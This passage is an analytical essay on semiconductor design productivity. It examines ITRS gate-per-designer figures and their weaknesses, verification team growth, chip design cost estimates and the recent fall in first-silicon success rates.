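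Copying a block within the same chip can produce larger gains. A team that designs a processor core with 10 million gates and uses it 16 times gets 160 million gates for the effort of designing one core and connecting the copies. Companies can also buy a complete cluster of 8 or 16 processors. Memory uses the most copying, since it repeats one small cell millions of times. Kahng cited a Japanese calculation that, at the productivity growth then expected, memory would have to fill 94% of a chip by 2014 to keep design effort constant.

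Copied blocks raise the gate count whether or not they make the chip more useful. On a sixteen-core chip, a program that can keep only four cores busy gains nothing from the other twelve. Kahng likewise argued that filling a chip with memory and reused logic does not create a high-value design.

### Faster computers, larger chips

Design software runs on chips that its earlier versions helped design. Each generation of computers can therefore speed up work on the next, but the next chip is also larger.

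Suppose a program's run time is proportional to the number of cells raised to the power 1.5. Doubling the cells multiplies the work by 2^1.5, or 2.83, so a computer that is twice as fast still takes 1.41 times as long. After ten doublings of both cell count and computer speed, the run takes 32 times as long. The exponent 1.5 is only an illustration, and the real figure differs between programs, but with any exponent above 1, run times grow if computer speed only doubles each time the number of cells does.

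Parallel computing can make up the difference, and it has mattered more since clock rates stopped rising. It speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. If a tenth of the run must happen in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole run more than ten times faster.

Dividing the chip into blocks helps more, because it also reduces the total work. The chief technology officer of Arteris, which sells on-chip networks, told Semiconductor Engineering that if a program can handle four million cells, the chip's architect keeps every block below that size, and a cluster of computers works on all the blocks at once.

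If run time grows as the 1.5 power of the number of cells, a single run on a chip with 100 million cells takes 125 times as long as a run on a block of four million (25^1.5 = 125). Running the chip as 25 separate blocks takes 25 times the work of one block, and 25 computers can finish them in the time one block takes. Dividing the chip therefore makes the job 125 times faster, with a factor of 5 from the smaller problems and 25 from the extra computers.

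This calculation leaves out the work of joining the blocks. Engineers have to choose the boundaries between blocks, and decide how much of each clock period a signal may spend on either side, before they have seen a layout. The software cannot move a cell across a boundary to improve the chip, so a poor division can force several blocks back through the design flow.

Design software can also save time when engineers change a design partway through a project. In 2001 the ITRS called for programs whose run time depends on how much of the design has changed, so that a small correction would not require another complete run.

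Faster computing raises an engineer's output only by reducing the time spent waiting for the computer. If waiting takes up 30% of the working week, software that gave instant answers would raise output by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Engineers can also use the time saved to try more alternatives, which improves the chip but does not raise productivity measured in gates. In this flow, engineers still did most of the work of choosing a method, writing the RTL and working out why a test failed, although language-model agents now do some of it.

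The ITRS cited estimates of about 6,000 researchers and developers of design tools worldwide, including academics. Kahng observed that a new method could take five to seven years to go from publication to production use. With a new node every two years, designers could be two or three nodes further on by then.

### More work for each transistor

Smaller nodes add design work beyond what comes from having more transistors. One cause is that wires interfere with each other. A signal has to charge its wire, and the charge needed depends partly on the voltage of the neighbouring wires. Kahng expected neighbours to account for over 80% of a wire's capacitance at future nodes.

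Suppose the share is 80%, and that a signal needs 100 units of charge when its neighbours are quiet. If they switch in the opposite direction at the same moment, their share counts double and the signal needs 180 units. If they switch in the same direction, it needs only 20. The delay along the same wire can therefore vary by a factor of roughly nine. This delay depends on when the neighbours switch, which depends on their own delays, so the timing program may have to repeat the calculation several times.

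A design needs timing checks for several operating conditions, because chips made from it vary in speed and run at different voltages and temperatures. A signal may arrive too late in slow conditions, or so early in fast conditions that it overwrites a value a register has not finished storing. In OpenROAD's tutorial, a version of the divisor circuit passes the fast check with 0.3 nanoseconds to spare but fails the slow check by 16 nanoseconds.

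Manufacturing, voltage and temperature each have two extremes, which makes eight combinations. If engineers also consider three possibilities for the wires and five power-saving modes, they have 120 cases to check. Not every case needs a full run, but someone has to decide which to leave out.

Layout rules have multiplied too. Older rules mostly set minimum widths and distances, whereas newer ones can depend on all the nearby shapes. If three shapes are all too close together to print with one mask, two masks can separate any pair but not all three. Kahng described a similar conflict for masks that shift the phase of light, where a layout could pass every rule check and still be impossible to manufacture.

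Factories also polish each layer flat, which works well only if metal covers it fairly evenly. Software therefore fills empty areas with unconnected pieces of metal. These change the capacitance of nearby wires, so engineers have to include them in the timing check.

Jeremiah Cessna, a product manager at Cadence, told Semiconductor Engineering that the new rules caused a labour shortage when the industry moved to FinFETs around 2012, with companies seeking every layout contractor they could find. They responded by limiting transistor sizes, arranging transistors in fixed rows, and building the rules into the software. Cessna reported no comparable jump in work between 16 nm and 7 nm, or between 7 nm and 3 nm. Cadence sells this software, so the account is not neutral, but the mechanism is plausible, because each design team has to handle a rule by hand until a software company programs it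 for all its customers.

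## The industry roadmap's figures on designer output, 1990 to 2013

In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, warned that chip factories were improving faster than chip designers. The number of transistors a factory could put on a chip was growing about 40% a year, while a design engineer's output was growing about 20%. Foster (2013) describes the warning in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* and adds that the industry never felt the effects of this gap.

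People often quote another pair of figures, 58% and 21%, for the same gap. These come from the 1997 edition of SIA's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, the American forerunner of the ITRS. The 58% is the yearly growth in transistors on the most complex chips. The 21% is the past improvement in designer productivity, but only "for processors". *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) gives a slightly older version, about 60% and 20%, from a chart dated March 1996.

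All three versions give designer productivity growth of about 20% a year. They differ on how fast chip complexity grows, with figures of either 58% a year, which doubles it every 18 months, or 40%, which doubles it every two years. The slower rate fits the record better, since it is close to the 25-month doubling that Burg and Ausubel found.

The choice matters a great deal for team size, because the difference compounds.

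| Version | Complexity, growth per year | Productivity, growth per year | Team size after ten years | A team of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 chart | 60% | 20% | 18-fold | 890 |
| 1997 national roadmap | 58% | 21% | 14-fold | 720 |
| SEMATECH, as Foster gives it | 40% | 20% | 5-fold | 230 |

The design group behind the national roadmap thought that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were becoming inefficient and hard to manage. On SEMATECH's figures, a team of 50 would still be just below that limit after ten years. On the roadmap's own figures, it would pass 250 in about six years, and the group's members agreed that "a crisis is approaching". Even their target for 2012 would not have closed the gap, since on a generous reading it meant productivity growth of 51% a year, short of 58%.

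There was little evidence for the 20% figure. Spencer, of SEMATECH, said the widening gap was the consensus view of a group of design experts, and the national roadmap gives no source for its 21% figure.

### A series for designer output

In 2001 the ITRS asked Gartner/Dataquest, a market research firm, to measure how many gates a designer could complete in a year and to estimate how much each major innovation had raised that number. The figures start at 4,000 gates, or 16,000 transistors, per designer in 1990, the year to which the ITRS dates the RTL method. That is 64 transistors per working day for the whole design job. In 1979 Lattin had called ten a day optimistic for layout alone.

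The ITRS extended the series in its 2011 edition.

| Year | Innovation | Multiplier | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL method (starting point) | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams run placement and routing themselves | 1.39 | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin engineer", who takes a block from RTL to layout | 1.64 | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks (2,500 to 74,999 gates) | 4.40 | 40,000 |
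| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks (75,000 to 1 million gates) | 1.39 | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated software from RTL to finished layout | 1.64 | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated software for verifying RTL | 1.38 | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling above RTL | 1.60 | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks (over 1 million gates) | 3.00 | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on one chip | 2.00 | 1,200,000 |
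| 2011 | Software prototypes of the chip, for programmers | 1.00 | 1,200,000 |

Output per designer rose 300-fold in 21 years, or 31.2% a year. That is well above the 20% in the warnings, but the two are compatible for the years before 1997, since the series grows only 18% a year from 1990 to 1995. Then a single entry, the reuse of small blocks, more than quadruples output. SEMATECH may have described the recent past correctly and assumed the trend would continue just as designers began to work differently.

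### How much came from reuse

The ITRS does not separate tools from reuse, but the split can be calculated from its entries. The gains from the three kinds of block reuse and from identical cores multiply to about 37 (4.40 × 1.39 × 3 × 2). The other five gains, which come from software, methods and more broadly skilled engineers, multiply to about 8. Over 21 years, this works out to 19% a year from reuse and copying and 10.5% a year from everything else.

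The "tall-thin engineer" entry is more a change in what one person can do than a piece of software. Without it, the gain from tools and methods falls to fivefold, or 8% a year.

If designers' output had risen only by the 8-fold gain from better tools while chip complexity grew 40% a year, design teams would have had to double in size about every three years.

This split probably understates what tools contributed. The starting point already includes the move to RTL, so the series doesn't count that move as a gain from tools. Reuse also depends on software, since synthesis programs adapt bought blocks to new processes.

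The series also overstates the gains from reuse. When a company buys a block, its own designers appear more productive, but the figure leaves out the work of the supplier's engineers. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) estimates that making a block reusable by others takes two to five times as much effort as designing it for one chip. If the factor is three and three companies use the block, each saves nearly all the work of designing it, but the industry as a whole saves nothing. With thirty users, the industry saves 90% of the effort. Gates per designer on the buyer's team would rise by the same amount in both cases.

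### The cost model

The ITRS used the series in its cost model, which multiplies designer-years by the yearly cost of an engineer and that engineer's software. In 1990, the engineer cost $181,568 and the software $99,301. The model normally raises the engineer's cost by 5% a year and the software's by 3.9%, with slower growth for some years after 2001.

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference chip | handheld organiser | portable consumer device |
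| Logic gates | 3 million | 48.9 million |
| Gates per designer-year | 91,000 | 1.2 million |
| Designer-years | 33 | 41 |
| Implied cost of a designer-year | $457,000 | $631,000 |
| Hardware design cost | $15.1 million | $25.7 million |
| Designer-years at 1990 productivity | 750 | 12,225 |
| Cost "without innovation" | $342 million | $7,708 million |

The number of gates rose 16-fold in ten years, while designer-years rose by less than a quarter. Most of the 71% rise in cost came from more expensive engineers and software. If keeping pace strictly means holding effort per chip constant, designers came very close, with effort growing about 2% a year.

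The ITRS gave prominence to the last row of the table, the cost if none of the innovations since 1993 had happened. That cost is $7.7 billion, compared with $25.7 million with the innovations, but the difference is not further evidence of rising productivity because it is calculated from the productivity figures. Both costs assume the same chip and the same cost per designer-year, so their ratio, 300, is the rise in productivity that went into the model. Similarly, for 2001, $342 million divided by $15.1 million is 22.7, which is also the ratio of 250 designers per million gates in 1990 to 11 in 2001.

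No one would have spent the $7.7 billion, either. A company that needed more than 12,000 designer-years for a portable device would have designed a simpler chip or written software for an existing one.

The small rise from 33 to 41 designer-years also depends on the choice of chip. The 2001 reference chip had 20 million transistors, 12 million for logic and 8 million for memory. In the 2013 edition, the portable chip had 1.57 billion logic transistors, according to ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013), or about 390 million gates at four transistors per gate. That is eight times the 2011 edition's figure for the same class of product. No product class grows that fast, so the group must have revised its model.

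In the 2013 edition, transistor counts grow 1.6-fold per two-year node. One node before the edition's example chip, a 2011 chip would have about 245 million gates and, at 1.2 million gates per designer-year, would take around 200 designer-years instead of 41. That estimate is probably too high, because a designer could produce more than 1.2 million gates a year if many of the additional gates were copies, as in a graphics processor. But since the result can change this much when the roadmap group updates its example, it is weak evidence that effort held steady.

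The ITRS put the cost of software for the 2011 chip at $14.1 million, bringing the total to $39.8 million. The software estimate relies on software prototypes, which let programmers start before the chip exists. The ITRS credits these prototypes with quadrupling programmers' output in 2011, the year of the edition. Without that gain, the software would have cost $56 million, more than twice as much as the hardware.

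### How far to trust the series

The ITRS's multipliers up to 2005 all follow from a short list of round numbers of designers per million gates: 250, 180, 110, 25, 18, 11, 8 and 5. Going from 250 designers to 180 is a gain of 38.9%, and going from 180 to 110 is a gain of 63.6%. The ITRS gives these percentages to one decimal place, which makes them look like measurements.

The numbers 25, 18 and 11 are also a tenth of 250, 180 and 110, which is why 38.9% and 63.6% each appear twice. Independent measurements of four innovations are unlikely to produce that pattern. The figures look much more like expert judgement, perhaps informed by real projects. The appendices that present the series do not report how many projects Gartner/Dataquest examined or how widely they varied.

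The figures after 2001 have an even weaker basis. The 2001 edition forecast a gain of 37.5% in 2003 from an "intelligent testbench", which would divide up the work of verification automatically, and 60% in 2005 from design above RTL. The 2011 edition lists the same percentages for the same years as past gains, but under the new names "RTL Functional Verification Tool Suite" and "Transactional Modeling". It moves the intelligent testbench to 2012, nine years later than first forecast, again with a gain of 37.5%. Probably nobody went back to measure the gains, though other tools may have delivered exactly what was predicted. The remaining entries, a tripling in 2007 and a doubling in 2009, are round numbers.

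Other estimates from the same period give very different levels of output. For 1999, a Japanese working group estimated 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, about 6 and 13 times the Gartner/Dataquest figure of 56,000. The Japanese figures may be no more exact, since 360,000 corresponds to 1,000 gates a day on 360 days a year, and few engineers work that many days.

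The 2001 edition gives inconsistent figures for the effort needed to design the organiser chip. One table assumes that ten people can design it in twelve months, or 10 designer-years, which requires an output of 300,000 gates per designer-year. In the edition's cost model, the same chip takes 33 designer-years.

The estimates for a single year differ so much that there is little reason to expect the growth rate to be accurate to within a few percentage points. An error in the growth rate matters more than one in the level, since an estimate that is six times too low in every year still gives the correct trend, while a few points of growth determine whether designers kept pace. Output rises 15-fold in ten years at 31% a year, compared with 9-fold at 25%.

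Kahng, a co-chair of the roadmap's design group, writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that spending on design software and research had stagnated, and that one of the group's main goals was to show the value of this work. He gives the cost model as an example of the group's advocacy.

Kahng also acknowledges that in 2007 the group forecast clock rates to grow 8% a year, although those of real products were already flattening. Its members feared that a forecast of no growth would hold back work on faster transistors that other products needed. The roadmap's figures thus served partly as targets and arguments, so they can't be treated like figures from a statistical office, though none of this shows that anyone inflated the productivity series.

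### What a gate is worth

Even an accurate count of gates would miss much of what designers produce. Numetrics, a company that sells productivity analysis, points out that neither transistor nor gate counts reflect how much harder some circuits are to design than others. Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, are usually more complex than digital circuits of the same size. In manufacturing, economists can measure productivity by value added, the selling price minus the cost of materials. Design teams have no such obvious measure, because a chip's price also depends on its factory, software and competitors.

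The ITRS cites a "Law of Observed Functionality" from consumer electronics, which holds that transistor counts rise exponentially while usefulness rises only linearly. If that is roughly right, a 300-fold rise in gates per designer greatly overstates the rise in useful output.

Identical cores, which double designer output in the 2009 entry, are the clearest example of the problem with measuring output in gates, because a program may leave some of the cores idle. Gates are still the right unit for the narrower purpose of estimating how many engineers a company needs to fill a chip of a given size.

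### Forecasts that can be checked

The forecasts of reuse were too optimistic. The 1997 national roadmap set targets for designers to reuse 40% of a chip's design that year, 70% by 2006 and 90% by 2012. By the Synopsys manager's account, perhaps half the blocks on a chip were reused around 2010 and 70% in 2020, which would be about 14 years later than the roadmap's 70% target. These are one supplier's round figures, and they count blocks, while the roadmap may have measured reuse differently.

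The roadmap group also underestimated how complex portable chips would become. Its 2001 assumptions about the organiser imply a chip with about 312 million logic transistors in 2013, but the 2013 reference chip has five times as many. By then, phones had taken over most of the functions of separate organisers, cameras and music players, which few people in 2001 were planning for.

A more pessimistic forecast also failed. In 2001, ITRS calculated that if productivity grew only 42% per node, or 12% a year with nodes three years apart, and the design team and chip stayed the same size, designers would have to fill about 95% of the chip with memory by 2016. The Japanese calculation Kahng cited in his 2001 talk had a similar result.

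Memory made up 40% of the transistors on the 2001 reference chip and 35% in 2013, so it did not come to dominate the chip. Its share of the area was smaller, because in the 2013 model a six-transistor memory cell takes up less than half as much space as a four-transistor gate. These shares are better evidence than the cost model that designers found ways to produce logic, because they do not rely on the productivity series. They do not show that designers did so with the same number of people, and the 2001 calculation had assumed just ten person-years.

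The figures after 2011 are forecasts, and they rise even faster. ITRS expected 4.9 million gates per designer-year in 2013, 19.8 million in 2017 and 95 million in 2025, a 79-fold rise in the 14 years from 2011. That is 37% a year, faster than in either of the series' first two decades. At the output forecast for 2025, about 21 people could design a two-billion-gate chip in a year. The last tripling was supposed to come from specifications that software could turn into a finished and tested design. Chip companies had no such general method in 2025, and engineers still wrote much of their RTL by hand. The forecasts should therefore not be treated as historical data, although a chart that joins them to the earlier values makes them easy to misread that way.

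### Density that products did not use

In 2013 the ITRS also reported a shortfall in density. Finer printing had continued to make it possible to double density with each node, but the density of actual products had risen only 1.6-fold per node since 2007. At that rate, a product would have about four times its original density after three nodes, while the printing would allow eight times.

The group called this the design capability gap. It concerns how tightly engineers can pack transistors, while the older design productivity gap concerns how many they have time to design.

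Manufacturing is part of the cause. In *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality* (2014), Kahng compares ways of printing a storage cell when moving from a 20 nm node to a 14 nm one. The cell shrinks to only 84% of its former area with two masks per layer, to 59% with three, and to 50% with a single EUV exposure. Small misalignments between masks also change the capacitance of many wires by more than 10%, so designers have to leave more room for error in their timing.

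Kahng thinks the restrictions from printing "may well be outweighed" by weaknesses in design methods and software. Much of the lost area is a safety margin. For example, factories space wires generously because the insulation between two wires slowly breaks down when they carry different voltages. The usual check assumes that neighbouring wires always carry opposite signals. Kahng and a colleague estimated how often they do in four test designs, and predicted lifetimes 1.7 to 2.8 times longer for the same layouts. A designer who trusted the better estimate could use some of that margin to move the wires closer together.

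Other margins allow for variation between transistors, errors in the factory's models, and the empty space that placement programs need. Each is reasonable on its own, but together they take up a lot of silicon. In the 2013 model of a portable chip, logic needs 64% more area than its gates alone, not counting the space lost in fitting large blocks together.

Kahng is an academic in design automation, so he has a professional interest in this diagnosis. Still, the wire example shows that some of the loss comes from crude analysis rather than a physical limit. He and the roadmap group thought better design could reduce the wasted space in logic to 63% of its 2013 level within six years, recovering about one node's worth of density, though both call the projection optimistic. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* adds that, under the revised models, controlling power is about 20% harder than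 the 2011 edition had predicted.

Gates per designer-year does not measure how tightly the gates are packed. A program that finishes a layout quickly but wastes a third of the area would therefore raise measured productivity while lowering density.

The shortfall in density also made it easier for designers to keep up. From 2001 to 2011, output per designer rose about 67% every two years, if the series is right. If density had doubled with each two-year node, a chip of constant area would have needed about 20% more designer-years each time. Because density rose only 1.6-fold, the same chip needed about 4% fewer.

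## Design costs, team sizes and chip failures since 2007

The ITRS series estimates how many gates a designer can produce, but it does not show whether companies had to hire more people. Surveys of working engineers are a better guide to that. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, has designed and analysed such surveys roughly every two years since 2007, and the Wilson Research Group, a market research firm, has collected the answers. Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it benefits when chip companies believe that verification is in trouble. The survey results were fairly reassuring until 2020, but since then far fewer participants have reported chips that worked the first time.

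### Why the predicted gap did not open

In 2013 Foster argued that the gap SEMATECH had warned about in 1997 had never appeared. Foster (2021), in *Out of the Verification Crisis*, says this was because design software kept improving and a market emerged for reusable blocks.

*Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster, 2017) includes a chart in which design productivity rises 100,000-fold after 1985. The chart compares the number of transistors that factories produce with the number of electronic engineers. This is a poor measure of design productivity because a phone processor that sells 100 million copies counts 100 million times, although engineers designed it only once.

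Team sizes are better evidence. According to Siemens EDA's edition of *Out of the verification crisis*, the average peak number of engineers that survey respondents reported on a project rose 32% for design engineers and 143% for verification engineers between 2007 and 2020. The 32% may be too low, because two other sources give higher figures. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* puts the growth in design engineers at about 3% a year over the same period, which compounds to 47%, and Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* gives a rise of 50% since 2007.

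By 2020 the average project had about as many verification engineers as designers. If the numbers were equal, the whole team had grown by 70–85% in 13 years, or 4–5% a year. If complexity had grown 40% a year and productivity only 20%, as in SEMATECH's warning, teams would have grown more than sevenfold. The predicted gap therefore did not appear for the average project, although teams probably still failed the strict test of constant effort per chip.

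Survey averages can hide large differences between designs, however. In the 2016 survey, 20% of designs had over 500 million gates, while more than two-thirds had under 80 million. Semiconductor Engineering concluded from the 2020 survey that productivity had risen roughly as fast as complexity since 2016, because teams had stayed the same size and the share of late projects had hardly changed. But Cessna of Cadence said in the same article that only teams designing single blocks had stayed the same size, while those designing the most advanced complete chips were growing.

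Peak team size also does not measure total effort, because it leaves out how long the team works. A team of 20 does twice as much work in three years as in 18 months, but the survey counts it as 20 in both cases. Semiconductor Engineering reported that design times had become shorter. If so, effort grew less than team size.

### How the shortage moved to verification

Foster also argued in his 2013 talk that verification effort was growing at a "double exponential rate", and that the methods that had closed the design gap would not be enough to close the verification gap. The phrase makes most sense as a description of the number of states a chip can be in. Ten storage elements, each holding a 0 or a 1, have 1,024 possible states. Twenty have about a million, and forty about a trillion. If the number of storage elements grows exponentially, the number of states grows as an exponential of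 an exponential.

No team tests every state, so effort doesn't have to grow that fast. But reuse probably helps less with verification than with design. In the Synopsys manager's example, going from 20 blocks to 60 meant only eight more to design, but the number of pairs of blocks rose from 190 to 1,770. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find out which ones do, even if every block works on its own.

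Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* puts verification complexity at roughly the square of design complexity, but the same magazine's *What Will That Chip Cost?* notes that verification costs have not historically risen that fast.

The staffing figures fit the second article better. According to Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, on the 2018 survey, the number of verification engineers per project grew 12.6% a year from 2007 to 2014, then levelled off until 2018. Seven years at 12.6% is a rise of about 130%, so nearly all of the 143% increase had happened by 2014. Foster gave his warning near the end of the steepest growth. Siemens EDA attributes the levelling off to better verification methods, which companies had to adopt because they had underestimated the work.

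Some industries expanded their verification teams later than others. Foster (2022) found that the number of verification engineers on car-chip projects grew by 13% a year from 2016 to 2020, compared with 6% for designers. This brought the teams closer to the one-to-one ratio that was already common elsewhere.

Verification still takes up most of an average team's time. Designers spent 47% of their time on it in 2020. If a team has equal numbers of designers and verification engineers, and the verification engineers do nothing else, almost three-quarters of the team's time goes to verification. Foster also reported in 2020 that processor projects often have five verification engineers for each designer, which would raise the share to about 90%.

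Better computers also used to help engineers verify the next generation of chips, but later they helped less. Simulation programs became faster as clock rates rose. When clock rates levelled off, Foster writes, simulation could no longer keep up with large designs that include processors and their software. Many companies now also use emulation, in which specialised hardware imitates the unfinished chip much faster than a program can. Others load the design into FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. A very large design has to be split across several FPGAs, which is often a major engineering project.

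Foster reported that in the 2020 survey the number of versions a chip needed before production had not increased since 2012, although designs had become more complex. A year later, he used the same survey in an essay to announce that "a verification crisis is upon us". He cited the findings that two-thirds of projects needed another version and two-thirds were late. Both problems were about as common in 2012, so they indicate a long-standing difficulty rather than a new crisis.

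### What it costs to design a chip

The most often quoted design costs come from IBS. In 2018 it estimated that a 5 nm chip would cost $542 million to design. Its estimate for a 2 nm chip is $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*).

The 34% increase between these figures is modest. Over the five to six years between the two nodes, it works out to 5–6% a year, close to the 5% annual rise that the ITRS assumed for engineers' pay. If IBS made the two estimates in the same way, they imply that the number of engineer-years per chip has hardly grown.

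The size of the cost estimates is harder to defend. Shilov explains that they assume a fairly large chip designed from scratch by a company with no existing design blocks. Start-ups seldom design chips that large, and they license whatever they can. Large companies can afford such chips, but they already have blocks and software from earlier products. Semiconductor Engineering says that no chip has ever cost as much as the published estimates, because no design starts from scratch, but it considers them the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs.

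IBS has also lowered its own estimates. Between 2014 and 2018 its figure for a 16 or 14 nm chip fell from about $310 million to $106 million, and for a 28 nm chip from about $85 million to $51 million. Either the first estimates were too high or design became much cheaper once engineers knew the node. Semiconductor Engineering calculated that a similar reduction would bring the 5 nm figure down to about $280 million.

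Software makes up 43% of the 2 nm estimate, and most software outlives the chip it was written for, as does a processor architecture. Suppose a company spends $600 million on an architecture and its software, then $80 million on each of five chips that use them. The first chip costs $680 million if all the shared spending is counted toward it, but the average across the five is $200 million. Nvidia works roughly like this, spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a platform and then making a family of chips from it.

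Buying blocks can also save a lot of design work. A manager at Arm, which licenses processor designs, told Semiconductor Engineering that one partner had saved 80 engineer-years on a high-end chip. At the 2011 cost of $631,000 per designer-year implied by the ITRS, the saving would be about $50 million, minus what the partner paid Arm.

Few companies publish what they spend, but start-ups provide some evidence because their total funding is often known. Innovium, which made chips for network switches, had raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021. Its total spending, including costs other than chip design, was therefore about $257 million, or $86 million for each of its three generations of chips, the last of which was at 7 nm. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* that several start-ups it worked with built 7 nm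 chips for $50–75 million each, including software and tape-out.

Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that his company, Taalas, more recently spent even less, $30 million, on its first product, with a team of 24. The chip has 53 billion transistors and uses TSMC's N6 process, which is related to its 7 nm process, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Taalas was two and a half years old, so its own staff can have put in at most 60 person-years. Assuming four transistors per gate, that is about 220 million gates per person-year, more than 180 times the ITRS figure for 2011.

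This does not show a 180-fold rise in design productivity. The chip is designed to run one small language model, with the model's parameters fixed in the hardware, so it can repeat a few simple structures an enormous number of times. Taalas also relies on outside partners, who are not counted among the 24 people.

Taalas is probably at the cheap end. Schirrmeister, Horner and Koelling (2025), in *10 Tips for First-Pass Silicon Success in AI Chip Development*, write that a custom AI chip can easily cost more than $100 million on an advanced node. They work for Synopsys, which sells tools to prevent expensive mistakes and so has an incentive to give a high figure, but theirs is still far below $725 million.

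In June 2025 two news sites reported the $725 million figure differently, though both cited the same article in Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, which credited it to supply-chain sources. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives it as the cost of developing one 2 nm chip, while TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) gives it as the cost of developing the whole 2 nm process. TrendForce's version is almost certainly right, because the figure matches the IBS estimate exactly. Based on Hutcheson's trend, research for the 2 nm process would cost about $4.5 billion.

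*TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC has counted four times as many customer tape-outs for 2 nm as it had for 3 nm at the same stage. This increase suggests that design costs are not shutting most companies out of new nodes. The AI boom has made expensive chips easier to pay for, so the increase does not prove that design has become cheap, but it makes $725 million an unlikely cost for designing a typical 2 nm chip.

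Mask costs have risen steeply, and better design software can do little to reduce them. A set of masks cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 90 to 45 nm, over $1 million at 28 nm and over $10 million at 7 nm, and SemiAnalysis expected it to approach $40 million at 3 nm. A start-up with a budget of $50–75 million at 7 nm would spend between a seventh and a fifth of it on masks alone.

### Fewer chips work the first time

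When a chip has a fault, the company must correct the design, replace at least some of the masks and wait months for new chips. Engineers call this a respin. First-silicon success means that a chip can go into production without a respin.

For about 20 years, roughly 30% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, without a respin. Tech Design Forum's *Smaller designs face greater risk of respins* reports that rate for 2014, and Foster's 2020 report gives 32%. The rate fell to 24% in 2022, then the lowest Siemens EDA had recorded, and to 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at 5%.

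| Survey | Where participants came from | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Industry lists | about 30% | 61% |
| 2020 | Industry lists | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | Industry lists | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | Sample provider | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | Sample provider | 5% | "most" |

The fall from 24% to 14.4% may come partly from a change in how Siemens EDA recruited survey participants. Its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 it found them through industry lists, including the members of its own training site. From 2024 it used a sample provider, a company that recruits people for surveys, and accepted only those with relevant experience. The recurring questions stayed the same, but more of the people answering them were responsible for whole systems.

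Siemens EDA was slow to make this change in survey recruitment clear. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, on the 2024 survey, still describes recruitment from industry lists. That description is probably out of date and the later paper right, since the later paper deals specifically with the change. In the meantime, the company presented the figures as a single trend. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* quotes a Siemens vice president on the fall in first-silicon success from 32% to 24% to 14%, and describes the AI-based verification tools the company had developed in response.

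Comparisons within each period are sounder, and both show the rate falling, from 32% to 24% under the old method and from 14.4% to 5% under the new one. Of the 604 participants in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, 320 worked on chips and the rest on FPGA designs, so 5% is about 16 people. If around 300 people answered for chips in 2024, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 percentage points. The actual difference was over 9 points, but many participants skipped some questions in 2024, which makes that year's figures less certain.

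Semiconductor Engineering's *Reduction In First Silicon Success* describes an earlier decline in the first-silicon success rate in the 2018 survey, which was 31% smaller than the previous survey and had more answers from small projects. The rate had recovered to 32% by 2020. The current decline has continued through three surveys, so it is less likely to be the result of one unusual sample.

Even so, the 5% is a share of survey participants, and the share of chips may differ. A project with 500 engineers is much more likely to have someone in the survey than a project with 20. If large projects fail more often, the success rate per chip is higher than 5%. In 2014, though, smaller designs had the greater risk of respins, so the rate per chip could also be lower.

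### Failing productivity, harder chips or different companies

Participants can name several causes of respins for one chip. Errors in logic and function have been a leading cause throughout. In 2020, 41% named the tuning of analog circuits, 11% safety features and 10% security features. Causes named in 2026 include firmware (the software built into a device), power, clocking and timing.

Many logic errors begin with the specification. Arturo Salz of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that specification problems caused more than 60% of respins. Engineers sometimes misread the specification, and companies also change it halfway through a project, which makes the verification team's plans obsolete. Faster design software does not solve that problem, but it can shorten the rework.

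Foster writes that the 2026 survey does not establish that any single factor, such as processors, AI hardware, safety or security, lowers first-silicon success.

He has nevertheless called the situation "Productivity Gap 2.0". In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, he argues that current methods are not working and that productivity has to rise significantly. Engineers are scarce, and the share of late projects rose to 75% in 2024. But neither lateness nor respins measures how much an engineer produces. A project is late if it misses its own schedule, and managers may have set shorter schedules.

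The same article gives an example in which they could be misleading. Matt Graham of Cadence describes companies that used to make one chip every 18 months and now want four or five a year, without hiring to match. If they succeed with roughly the same staff, they finish at least six times as many chips per engineer, even though each chip gets less attention and is more likely to need a respin. Many of these chips are presumably variations on one design, so the real gain is smaller than sixfold.

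Some companies also choose to make several versions of a chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Do Chips Really Work The First Time?* describes companies that tape out early to get chips for testing and software development, and do not regard the next version as a sign of failure. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. When customers are waiting for AI chips, reaching the market a few months earlier can be worth more than the price of a set of masks. A survey that only counts versions before production does not distinguish planned respins from unplanned ones.

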